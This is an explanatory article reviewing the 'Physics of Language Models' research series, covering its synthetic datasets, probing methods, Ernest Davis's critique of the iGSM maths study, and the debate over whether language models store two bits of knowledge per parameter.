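# Criticisms of Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's synthetic experiments on language models, and how far their results generalise

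## What did Allen-Zhu and Li do, and what do they claim it shows?

"Physics of Language Models" is a series of research papers about how language models handle grammar, reasoning and factual knowledge. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, a research scientist at Meta's FAIR laboratory, and Yuanzhi Li, of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, started it in May 2023. Tian Ye and Zicheng Xu joined them for the papers on arithmetic, and Allen-Zhu wrote the 2025 paper on model architecture alone. The researchers write programs that generate artificial text, train small models only on that text, and then examine what the models can do and what happens inside them. They do little with commercial systems. They draw conclusions about language models in general from these experiments, and most of the criticism concerns that generalisation.

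Allen-Zhu has a first degree in physics from Tsinghua University and a doctorate from MIT, and worked on the mathematics of deep learning at Microsoft Research before moving to Meta, according to *Zeyuan Allen-Zhu*, a speaker page from Yale's data science institute (FDS). The papers appeared in the field's usual venues: Part 1 in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, four later parts at the ICLR 2025 conference and Part 4.1 at NeurIPS 2025, according to ML Anthology's bibliography page *Allen-Zhu, Zeyuan*.

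### The method

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The models in these papers are neural networks, most of them transformers (the design behind GPT and Llama). A network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, and "model size" means the number of parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the parameters start at random values. The model processes text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model assigns a higher probability to the true next tokens. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with their answers.

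Companies pretrain commercial models largely on natural data, which is text written by people and mostly collected from the web. Allen-Zhu and Li instead use synthetic data, which a program generates from known rules, so the experimenter knows everything in it.

*Physics of Language Models*, the abstract of a 2024 tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes Allen-Zhu and Li's approach. They divide "intelligence" into dimensions such as language structure, reasoning and knowledge, and build synthetic data for each. They pretrain models while changing the amount, type, difficulty or format of the data to see which factor affects the result, then examine the models' internal workings. Their stated aim is to find "universal laws of all LLMs" (large language models), rather than facts about one version of GPT or Llama.

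Allen-Zhu and Li examine the inside of their models mostly by probing. As a transformer processes a text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called activations, 768 of them in the model they use most. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something about the text from these activations, for example a person's employer from the activations at that person's name. Most of their probes are linear or nearly so, because a classifier that simple can succeed only if the activations already contain the information in a simple form, whereas a more powerful one might work out the answer itself.

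### The artificial texts

The oldest family of data comes from context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules. In one grammar from *Physics of Language Models*, Part 1 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), the symbol 10 can become 9 7 9, a 9 can become 3 3 or 1 1, and a 7 can become 2 2 1. These rules can turn 10 into 3 3 2 2 1 1 1. The digits 1, 2 and 3 are the "words" of this language, and the higher numbers work like grammatical categories. A full sentence starts as a single root symbol, expands through several layers of rules, and can reach 729 digits.

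The rules overlap on purpose, so the pair 1 2 can be a complete 8 or the beginning of a 9, and a reader may have to look far along the string to tell which. Parsing such strings typically takes dynamic programming, which stores the possible readings of short stretches and combines them into readings of longer ones. The model receives only the digits, not the rules. The better GPT variants still learned to complete strings correctly most of the time, and probes recovered the hidden categories from the activations almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li rejected English grammar as too easy. Sentences from a grammar based on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English, averaged 28 tokens, and a model with about 100,000 parameters could learn that grammar. They also chose a neatly layered family of grammars to make the model's internal workings as easy to see as possible, and they do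 not claim to cover all grammars.

To study reasoning, Ye, Xu and colleagues built iGSM in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1 (2024). iGSM is an unlimited supply of arithmetic word problems modelled on GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school mathematics. In their easy example, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and Central High has as many film studios as those two numbers added together. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that the count returns to 0 after 22, so the sum is 7 instead of 30. Three more quantities lead to the answer, that Central High has 16 backpacks. The program shuffles the sentences and adds unnecessary quantities, while the worked solutions used for training contain only the necessary steps. The trained model scored 99% on new problems of the same kind. It was trained on problems of up to 21 operations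 and also did well on longer ones, in tests that went up to 32. Part 2.2 uses iGSM to study how models learn from mistakes.

Parts 3.1 to 3.3 are about facts and use biographies of invented people such as Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A program picks each person's attributes at random, except the city of work, which the employer determines. It then writes one sentence for each attribute from a stock of about 50 templates. In a second version, Meta's language model Llama writes the biographies in a freer style.

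Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. This is the method at its most persuasive, because a single change in the data decides the outcome. With one biography per person and a fixed order of sentences, the model could recite the text but could hardly answer questions about it, whatever the model size or length of training. With several differently worded or shuffled biographies per person, accuracy rose sharply. Probes could recover a person's attributes from the activations at the name only in the second case. Part 3.2 studies how models manipulate stored facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3, raised the population to as many as 20 million and measured how much knowledge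 a model can store, which gave the much-quoted figure of two bits per parameter.

The last family is a test bench for rival architectures. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, uses five tasks, each meant to isolate one skill:

- Depo, for depth of reasoning, gives the model a set of links from each item to the next and asks which item comes, say, eight links after a given one, with no written working.
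- Brevo, for breadth, asks for everything on which a given item directly or indirectly depends, in a valid order.
- Capo measures the storage of synthetic biographies.
- Mano gives a short arithmetic expression with the operators in front, again modulo 23. From + × 5 6 − 4 9 the model must produce 2 straight away, since 30 minus 5 is 25.
- Lano returns to hierarchical language structure, the subject of Part 1.

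Allen-Zhu used these tasks to argue for "Canon layers", small added components that mix information between neighbouring tokens.

Nearly all the models are small. The standard one is GPT2-small, with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, updated with a newer way of encoding word order. Part 3.1 uses models of up to 682 million parameters, but only to check a negative result. The conference version of Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) covers networks of 2 to 28 layers. One of its larger runs took eight and a half days on 64 A100 processors, and the authors write that they see no need to scale up further in this setting. The largest Llama model they mention has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT2-small. The newest work uses larger models than the earlier parts, and Allen-Zhu's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists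 models of 1 and 8 billion parameters under Part 4.2.

### Why the authors avoid natural text

The first problem with testing existing models is contamination. These models learned mostly from the public internet, and Ye and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many mathematics problems that text contained. Even if the GSM8K questions themselves were absent, near-copies with different numbers may have been present, so a correct answer could come from reasoning or recall. Training a new model on GSM8K is not a good alternative, because its training set has only about 7,500 problems, and variants written by GPT-4 might follow the same few patterns. With iGSM, Ye and colleagues can guarantee that the test problems use solution patterns absent from training. They assign each pattern a number from 0 to 22, train on patterns numbered below 17 and test on the rest.

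Facts raise the same difficulty. A model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have extracted it from a biography, or its training data may have included that exact question. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that filtering the data would help, since the question could remain there in French or in broken English.

Benchmarks also mix skills together. On one test of world knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 63.6% and the 7-billion version 48.9%. Allen-Zhu and Li ask whether ten times the parameters really gave the model only 1.3 times the knowledge, which can't be determined from the scores. Allen-Zhu argues that prediction error on ordinary text is no better a guide, because some architectures reduce it quickly by memorising but still reason badly. Noise makes models even harder to compare. When researchers train models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a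 common scale for universities, a different random start or order of data can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%, as much as many of the differences they hope to detect.

Part 1 gives a further reason, which gets less attention than it deserves. To say that a network carries out some algorithm, a researcher must already have an algorithm to compare it with. One exists for context-free grammars, but not for most of what impressive models do.

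Critics accept a good part of this. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found almost nothing to like in Part 2.1, but his review, *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), also names contamination as an obstacle, along with the impossibility of running controlled training experiments on models like GPT-4. These are reasons to distrust evidence from natural text, but they give no reason to think that a result from artificial text carries over. Ye and colleagues gained control by deliberately removing common sense and large-number arithmetic from their problems, and a model trained on natural text has to cope with both.

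### Four kinds of claim

The papers make claims of at least four kinds, and each needs different evidence before anyone can extend it to other models.

Claims that a model *can* do something are the easiest to extend. One sound demonstration that a 12-layer transformer solves iGSM problems longer than any in its training data is enough to show that transformers can do this. It doesn't show that GPT-4 can, though even Davis grants that a large language model "might" have an ability shown in such a system. Claims of inability are harder to extend, because another training recipe may succeed where Allen-Zhu and Li's recipes failed. One such claim is that models cannot answer questions about facts that appeared in only one wording in their training data.

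Claims about *how* a model does something need more evidence. Part 1 suggests that GPT models parse by a procedure like dynamic programming, and Part 2.1 suggests that the model works out which quantities it will need before it writes the first step of a solution. Two networks can reach the same answers by different methods, so showing that a second network uses the same method requires evidence from inside it, or at least a distinctive pattern in its errors. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-4 makes similar mistakes, but this is the weaker kind of evidence, and they acknowledge that they cannot probe the model.

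A claim about a numerical constant is even more open to challenge. Allen-Zhu and Li's slides for *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3, call two bits per parameter "a universal law". For this to be true, the number must stay the same across model sizes, kinds of data and training recipes, and other researchers should get the same number using their own methods.

The most practically useful claims are rankings of model designs, because developers can use them to decide what to build. Ye and colleagues found that a 16-layer model solved harder iGSM problems than a 4-layer model of twice the size, and concluded that depth matters for reasoning. Such a ranking can hold at larger scale even if every score changes. But rankings can also depend on the training conditions, sometimes within a single paper. In Part 3.3, GPT2's architecture stores about 1.3 times as much knowledge as Llama's and Mistral's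 when each fact appears 100 times in training, but the gap almost disappears at 1,000 exposures. Testing whether a ranking generalises would require repeating the same comparison with larger models and natural text.

The claims are also stronger in the slides for *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1 than in the paper itself. In the paper, the authors "refrain from overstating" that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4. In the slides, they attribute the reasoning skills to "LLMs" without that qualification, and add that their result on depth refutes OpenAI's scaling law, which they summarise as "only size matters". A fair objection to the slides may therefore not apply to the paper.

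### The published criticism

Davis wrote the one full-length critical review, dated August 3, 2024, days after the paper it reviews. It covers iGSM and the conclusions that Ye and colleagues draw from it. Davis does not criticise the whole series, and cites Part 1 as an example of what an idealised study should look like.

Other challenges are experimental. Researchers have measured the storage capacity of language models with their own methods, and have trained models on synthetic biographies mixed with web text to see whether the results of Part 3 still hold. Some follow-up work supports Allen-Zhu and Li. In a later version of Part 3.1, they report that Jiang and colleagues confirmed its results on Llama-7B, which Meta had already pretrained on ordinary text.

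## Do the artificial maths problems and the probes show how language models reason?

Davis reprints the short iGSM problem about Central High's backpacks, and working through it shows what the dataset asks of a model. The text has six shuffled sentences, such as "The number of each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 13", and then asks how many backpacks Central High has. Behind the text is a dependency graph, a diagram with a point for every quantity and an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it. Six quantities lead to the answer:

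| Quantity | How to compute it | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| School daypacks in each dance studio | given | 17 |
| Messenger backpacks in each film studio | given | 13 |
| Film studios at Central High | 17 + 13 = 30 | 7 |
| School daypacks in each film studio | 12 + 13 + 7 = 32 | 9 |
| Backpacks of both kinds in each film studio | 9 + 13 = 22 | 22 |
| Backpacks at Central High | 7 × 22 = 154 | 16 |

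The arithmetic is modulo 23, so 17 + 13 = 30 becomes 7, and 154 = 6 × 23 + 16 becomes 16. Two of the six sentences are about the studios at Riverview High, which don't affect the answer. The last two rows of the table don't correspond to any sentence in the problem. The problem doesn't state that school daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks, so a model has to learn that from other problems.

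### What the trained models could do

Ye and colleagues trained some models on problems of up to 15 operations and others on problems of up to 21. (The backpack problem takes seven.) They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. Accuracy fell gradually from about 99% once problems grew longer than those in training. When the question came last, the model trained on up to 21 operations solved 94% of problems with 28 operations and 83% of those with 32.

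The trained models also wrote almost no unnecessary steps on ordinary test problems, and fewer than one per solution when the researchers swapped in a different question. They could have reached the right answers by computing every quantity as soon as its inputs were available, including unneeded ones such as Riverview's studios. The training solutions contained only necessary steps, so training favoured solutions without extra ones. The result is still notable because a model has to pick out the relevant quantities without any written working.

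To study depth, the researchers compared models with 4 to 20 layers. On problems with 32 operations and the question last, a wide 4-layer model scored 27%, while a 20-layer model of about half the size scored 87%. An 8-layer model of the smaller size already reached 82%, so most of the gain came by eight layers. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that four layers are too few than that adding layers beyond eight keeps helping.

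Ye and colleagues think depth matters because the model plans silently. Using probes, they found that shallow layers pick out the needed quantities closest to the question in the dependency graph, and that deeper layers reach the more distant ones. They add that a model needs less depth if it writes its planning down, and that one layer may carry out several planning steps. Davis objects that, taken at face value, the claim would mean that no model of fixed depth could produce a long proof, and that the qualifications leave nothing of interest in it. The first objection goes too far, because the claim is about planning before the first written step, and a model can write a proof one step at a time. The second has some force for models that write out long working before they answer.

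### Davis's case against the problems

Davis thinks that iGSM problems bear no resemblance to real word problems. Many of the sentences are gibberish, such as one that begins "The number of each The Fresh Market's Ice Cream equals 13 more than", and correcting the plurals would not make them sensible. The problems all follow one narrow template, and solving them takes no common sense. By contrast, in a GSM8K problem about a Mrs. Lim who sells milk, the reader must know that a sale leaves her with less milk and more money, and that milking her cows "twice a day" is not a reason to multiply by two. iGSM also uses arithmetic modulo 23, in which seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies in total.

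Ye and his co-authors left out common sense on purpose, so that objection limits what their results can show but doesn't expose a mistake. For the arithmetic, Davis proposes first giving every quantity a small, plausible value and then writing sentences that fit. This would avoid huge numbers and strange sums, though a model could then rule out many wrong answers by their size alone. In the 2025 conference version, Ye and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a wrong answer should reveal a failure of reasoning, not of multiplication. They add that their conclusions also hold modulo 2003, but give no figures for this there.

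Davis's criticism of the dataset's diversity is weaker. Ye and colleagues estimate that problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution templates. Davis calls this a small number, equivalent to about 3.9 choices per operation, and compares it with more than 10^50 meaningful English sentences of 15 words. The 15th root of 7 billion is about 4.5, not 3.9. More importantly, the two counts measure different things. A solution template is what remains after the researchers remove the names, the numbers, the choice of letters and the order of the sentences, so it records only the structure of the calculation. GSM8K's training set has roughly 7,500 problems and can't contain more templates than that. iGSM is therefore far more varied than GSM8K in structure but far less varied in language. Structural variety is what matters for testing whether a model has memorised solutions. But the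 paper doesn't always make clear that "highly diverse" refers only to structure, and a reader could easily take the phrase to cover the language too.

Davis also says that the test problems differ from the training problems only in length, and compares the result to an image classifier trained on cats and toasters that then separates dogs from blenders. The wording is the same in both sets. But Ye and colleagues also kept the solution templates of the two sets separate, and they explain in the conference version that the longer problems had a similar number of tokens to the training texts. The model therefore had to handle more steps of reasoning, not just more text, which is a narrow kind of generalisation but more than Davis allows.

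He complains that he could not find the size of the training set. The paper states no total because the program kept generating new problems during training, but the appendix gives the batch sizes, text lengths and numbers of steps, which multiply out to about 39 billion tokens for the easier family of problems and 52 billion for the harder one. He also complains that the dataset was unpublished. The conference version links to public code for the generator, and Ecosyste.ms' *GSM8K Generator* lists a modified copy by another programmer.

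Davis argues that a transformer trained only on such text is not a language model, and that its abilities are hardly closer to GPT-2's than those of a 1990s k-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Ye and his co-authors apply "language model" to any network trained to predict the next token. The comparison also understates the network's abilities, because a k-gram model could not follow dependencies across shuffled sentences. But Davis is right that training text can shape behaviour as much as architecture does, and experiments confined to iGSM cannot show how much that matters.

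He expects the reply that he has missed the point, because the setting is meant to be abstract. His answer is that the experiment could then have used bare equations modulo 23 instead of word problems, and he would not have criticised a paper that presented it that way. Ye and colleagues do give a reason for the words. The names belong to categories, with about 100 kinds of classroom for instance, and the model must learn the categories from many problems before it can add up "backpacks". Bare equations would spell those sums out. However, made-up symbols sorted into the same categories would serve this purpose equally well. The words make the task harder, but they provide no evidence about how a model handles English, and "Grade-School Math" in the title overstates what the data can show.

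Davis accepts only one result without reservation, that the model learns to write the shortest solutions. He finds it well supported and rather interesting.

### Did the model learn a skill it did not need?

The paper's boldest claim is that a language model learned skills beyond those it needs to fit its training data. Before the model sees any question, a probe can tell with about 99% accuracy whether one quantity depends on another, even when the answer requires neither. Ye and colleagues call this the first evidence, to their knowledge, of a language model learning such skills, and a possible hint of where the "G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence) comes from.

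Davis replies that they have mistaken the task. The model learns to predict the next token, and knowing the dependencies probably helps with that. His objection holds only if the model was trained to predict the problem text as well as the solution. The paper does not say this outright, but it does say that the training data consisted of problems and solutions strung together, and it mentions no step that excludes the problems from the training objective, so he is probably right.

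His objection is stronger than he realised, because the program never builds a problem whose dependency graph contains a cycle. Once the text has made Central High's film studios depend on the daypacks in each dance studio, a later sentence cannot define those daypacks in terms of the film studios. A model that tracks every dependency can rule out such sentences, and will therefore predict the problem text slightly better. Preparing for any question that could follow cannot fully explain why the model tracks them, because the probe does nearly as well when the question comes first. Retraining a model with only the solutions counting towards the objective, and then repeating the probe, would settle the matter, but the paper reports no such experiment.

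### How the probes work

Davis says he did not examine the probing methods and is not an expert on them. This is a large gap in his review, because the claims about hidden reasoning depend on the probes.

Part 3.1, on biographies, has the simpler design. Allen-Zhu and Li freeze a trained model, so that its parameters no longer change, and feed it a biography. They mark six positions in the text, each just before one of the person's attributes first appears. At each position they train a linear classifier on the last layer's activations to predict each of the six attributes, which makes 36 tasks.

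They also allow one change to the model's input. A model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which supplies the token's initial list of numbers. The researchers add a trainable "rank-2 update" to this table, which shifts every token's list along two shared directions, by amounts that can differ from token to token. With GPT-2's standard vocabulary, the update has about 100,000 adjustable numbers. It is meant to help the frozen model adapt to the new task, but it also means the probe does more than read activations.

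Part 2.1 needs a more elaborate probe, because its questions are about particular quantities. To ask whether a quantity is necessary, Ye and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They cut the text off at the end of the question, before the first step of the solution.
2. They append the name of the quantity between two special markers.
3. They run the frozen model on this text, with a trainable rank-8 update to the embedding table.
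4. They train a linear classifier to answer yes or no from the last layer's activations at the closing marker.

The classifier was right 99.6% of the time on problems with 21 operations and 95.5% on those with 32. Similar probes are trained to predict whether the model has already computed a quantity, what its value is, and whether the model could compute it next.

A well-known worry about probes is that the classifier may learn the task itself instead of finding an answer that the model has already worked out. There is little risk of this with the biographies, because each person's employer is random and can't be computed from the name. When applied just after the name, the probe predicts the employer with about 2% accuracy if the model was trained on one biography per person, and nearly 100% if it was trained on five reworded and shuffled ones. The probe's design is the same in both cases,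 so the difference must come from the trained model.

The iGSM probes do not have this protection, because the text of the problem contains everything needed to work out the answer. The probes have few trainable parameters, but the researchers trained them for 100,000 steps on more than 12 million examples. Another weakness is that the name of the quantity comes after the question and then passes through every layer of the frozen model, so the network may work out whether the quantity is necessary only after the name appears. High accuracy shows that the trained network can readily produce the answer, but it does not establish the paper's claim that the model "already knows the full list" before it starts to write.

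Ye and colleagues did run several checks. They tried the same probes on a network with random, untrained parameters, and the probes did much worse. They used separate solution templates for training and testing the probes. Because a probe that always answered "no" would be right about dependencies 83% of the time, they also reported accuracy separately for the "yes" and "no" cases. The comparison with a random network shows that training matters, but a trained network would also give a probe better material from which to compute its own answer. Researchers often test for this with a control task, in which they train the same probe on arbitrary but consistent labels for the inputs. If the probe learns those labels too, its success on the real task is weak evidence that the network had already computed the answer. The paper reports no control task, and no trial without the change to the embedding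 table.

### Does the model use what the probes find?

A probe may also find information that has no effect on the model's output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) combined linear probes with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. In most of the models tested, including Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, probes found information about the coming text at a line break. Patching showed that the output depended on the last word instead.

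Later studies of planning therefore require more evidence than a successful probe. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts planning as successful only if the hidden representation causally affects both the planned words and the words leading up to them, and reports evidence of such planning in 23 models with openly available parameters. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) applied a similar two-part test to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found that it planned on some tasks and improvised on others, with no clear pattern. Gemma improvised on one poem task for which earlier work had shown Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku planning, and both models wrote valid poems.

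This also weakens Davis's argument that the probe for necessary quantities adds nothing because a model could not write the shortest solution without working out all of it first. A model could instead choose one necessary quantity at a time, working out the next after writing each step, and its behaviour alone cannot rule this out.

Ye and colleagues connect their probes to behaviour through the model's mistakes. Sometimes a model includes an unnecessary quantity in an otherwise correct solution. On the longest problems with a swapped question, the probe had wrongly classed 76% of those quantities as necessary, against an error rate of 8% over all quantities. This is good evidence that the probe and the model's writing draw on the same information inside the model. The evidence about wrong answers is more mixed. The researchers say that these stem mainly from the model misjudging which quantity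 is both necessary and ready to compute. Yet the probe for this judgement had correctly classed the first wrong quantity in roughly half of the failed solutions. Davis rightly says that such findings describe the mistakes without explaining them. They show that many errors begin before the model writes them down, but not what causes them.

The paper lacks a direct intervention experiment. A researcher could alter the activations until the probe switches a quantity from "necessary" to "unnecessary", then check whether the model leaves that quantity out of the solution. iGSM suits this test unusually well because the experimenter knows every dependency and can tell exactly how the solution should change. The generator is public, so other groups could run the test too. No independent team appears to have repeated or disputed the iGSM findings so far. Ye and his co-authors do not appear to have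 answered Davis in print, and the conference version does not cite him.

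## Is two bits per parameter a law?

Outside groups have tested the figure of two bits per parameter more than the iGSM findings. Several have measured how much language models can store, with results from about 0.8 to nearly 4 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is very steady within their own setup, but it depends on how a model is trained and what it is trained on, and it is not a limit on what a transformer can store.

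### How the measure works

Allen-Zhu and Li treat a piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996), and measure it in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one value from a list of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits. Their program draws every value at random from a list of known length, which makes the information in a biography easy to add up. With one million people, it comes to about 55 bits each:

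| Item | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 160 million, of which one million are in use | 7.3 |
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |

The city of work adds nothing, because the employer determines it. Names add so few bits because the model only has to learn which million of the 160 million possible names exist. Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so at best it gives each real name a probability of one in a million instead of one in 160 million. That is an improvement by a factor of 160, or 7.3 bits.

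One million biographies hold about 55 million bits, so at two bits per parameter a model needs about 27 million parameters to store them. In the experiments, models learned almost everything when the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 30 million parameters would be a safer choice.

Many models learn the facts only partly, so Allen-Zhu and Li calculate the stored bits from the model's loss. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Suppose the model gives a person's true employer a probability of 1 in 263. It is only guessing, and has stored none of the 8 bits. If it gives the true employer a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains and it has stored about 7. The researchers add up the loss on names and values only, since a phrase like "spent her early years in" tells a reader nothing about a particular person.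 The capacity ratio is then:

N × (log₂ N₀ − name loss + log₂ S₀ − value loss) ÷ P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. Both losses are averages per person, in bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove a theorem that justifies the formula. Any model that reaches these losses on randomly drawn facts must, on average over the possible datasets, hold at least about this many bits in its parameters. The facts have to be random because an engineer could build one fixed dataset into a model's design and need no parameters. The theorem sets only a minimum on what the parameters contain, so the claim that models store no more than two bits per parameter rests on experiments.

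The way parameters are counted matters when applying the two-bit figure to other models. The researchers leave out the parameters for tokens that never occur in the biographies, which use only 3,275 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so they count GPT2-small as 88 million parameters instead of 124 million. On the usual count, two bits per parameter for that model would become about 1.4. The exclusion is reasonable and makes less difference in large models, but published model sizes include these parameters.

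The measure also includes facts that a model can recite but can't use, as in Part 3.1. When each person had a single biography in fixed wording, the models still stored nearly two bits per parameter. With varied wording, the models could use the knowledge, and only those right at the limit did worse at answering questions than at reciting, by a factor of about 1.2.

### What the number depends on

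At 1,000 exposures, GPT2 models of 1 million to 500 million parameters reached a peak of at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth, width and the form of the facts made little difference. When the researchers replaced the biographies with lists of ID numbers, with up to 50 attributes per person and up to 50 parts per value, the peak was again at least 2. This is strong evidence for a stable number in this setting. The evidence is weaker for large populations, because for those of two million or more at 1,000 exposures, the researchers trained only one model size per population, chosen because it was close to the two-bit limit.

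The number changes with the amount of training, and the effect of the architecture changes with it. In this table, some values are conversions of ratios that the paper reports:

| Design | Bits per parameter, 100 exposures | Bits per parameter, 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | about 1 | about 2 |
| Llama or Mistral | about 0.8 | about 2 |
| GPT2 without MLP layers | below 0.7 | about 2 |
| Mixture of experts | about 0.7 | about 1.5 |

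MLP layers are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLP layers, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The model tested had 32 experts per layer and used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the weakness of Llama and Mistral at 100 exposures to their "gated" MLP layers, which are harder to train. Replacing them with ordinary MLP layers closed most of the gap.

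Capacity also depends on numerical precision. The researchers trained their models with 16-bit numbers and then rounded the parameters. Rounding to 8 bits (int8) caused no measurable loss, but rounding to 4 bits (int4) cut the capacity ratio to 0.7. They suggested that good 4-bit models might also need low precision during training. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this in *Linger and Lose* (2026), using the same kind of biographies and models of 2.5 to 50 million parameters. Their smallest 4-bit model kept 89% of the capacity of a 16-bit model, but their largest kept only 32%. Even at 8 bits, the share fell from 98% to 75% as the models grew.

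Much of the capacity lost at very low precision was lost because of the training schedule. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models whose main weights could take only three values. Knowledge built up in these models and then collapsed late in training, after the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, had fallen into a harmful range. Keeping the rate high for longer multiplied the final capacity of the 50-million-parameter model by 4.3. One of their three 16-bit runs at that size also collapsed, so even at ordinary precision 1,000 exposures do not guarantee the expected capacity.

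According to the abstract of Part 3.3, language models "can and only can" store two bits per parameter, even when rounded to int8. The abstract doesn't mention the 1,000 exposures. The paper's conclusion limits the law to a "sufficiently-trained" transformer, meaning one whose loss has stopped falling. The claim fits the biography experiments well under that condition, but the paper's own results at 100 exposures contradict the unqualified version. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a model would store rarer facts at about one bit per parameter. The figure falls further when the facts are mixed with other text.

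### Why other researchers get 3.6 bits, or 0.8

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries 11 bits and a string 704. The strings have no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting a training string must come from memory. They increased the number of strings until the total memorised stopped rising, and took the maximum as the model's capacity. One model with 1.06 million parameters stored 3.75 million bits, equivalent to about 5,300 complete strings.

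Average capacity was about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.8 in fp32, a 32-bit format. Doubling the bits used to store each parameter therefore raised capacity by less than 10%. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues' figure is 1.8 times as large as Allen-Zhu and Li's, which is a big difference for something presented as a precise constant, though they call theirs only "slightly larger". They also mistakenly write that Allen-Zhu and Li made their estimate "via quantization" (rounding the parameters). The two-bit figure comes from the loss of models trained at 16 bits, and the rounding was a separate test afterwards.

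The experiment with random strings counts every token as stored information, while the one with biographies counts only the names and values, even though the model must also learn to write the sentences around them. Learning those sentences can't explain much of the gap, though, because all the biographies draw on the same stock of templates. As the population grows, the templates take up a smaller share of the model, yet the model still stores about two bits per parameter.

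Longer training is another possible explanation. Morris and his co-authors trained each model for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings, so a model would see each string in a set of 16,000 about 128,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for each biography. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same kind of random strings and found that training length matters. With all its parameters trained, a 2.2-million-parameter model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the total was still rising slowly.

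But their batch and dataset sizes imply that each string had appeared fewer than 400 times by the first of those measurements, when the model had already passed three bits per parameter. That is less repetition than the biographies received. So either the kind of material or some other difference in the training must also matter, and neither Part 3.3 nor the random-string experiments show which.

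The higher figure shows that a transformer can hold more than two bits per parameter, but two bits could still be the usual amount stored for facts about people after 1,000 exposures. The 3.6 figure isn't a ceiling either, since Morris and colleagues point out that training may not find the best way to store the data, and that they have measured only a lower bound.

Tan and colleagues add a reason to doubt that parameter count alone could determine how many bits a model stores per parameter. They mainly studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. Adapters with nearly the same number of weights stored 3.06 bits per weight when attached to MLP layers, but 2.03 when attached to attention layers, which move information between tokens. Attention layers did better in Part 3.3, where GPT2 still reached two bits without any MLP layers. The comparison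 is loose because the network around an adapter can't change.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. They were studying grokking, in which a model fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones, and needed to estimate the capacity of their own networks, which had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Each training example consisted of four random tokens and a random label, and only the label, at just under 7 bits, counted as stored information.

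The training also worked against memorisation. Song and Ye used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li had removed it. Song and Ye's weight decay, which constantly pulls parameters towards zero, was at least 50 times as strong as in Part 3.3's runs at 1,000 exposures. They trained for at most 5,000 passes through the data, and stopped earlier if the loss stopped improving. They describe their result as the storage that these models achieved, not an upper limit for the architecture. The result shows how much the number of bits stored per parameter can vary with the training, but it is not evidence that Allen-Zhu and Li measured wrongly.

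### Could a 7-billion-parameter model hold Wikipedia?

The most quoted consequence of the two-bit figure is that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. For the comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and estimate that textbooks contain fewer than 16 billion words once overlaps are removed. In a footnote, they write that they "believe" these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, but they did not extract and count the facts in any sample of the text.

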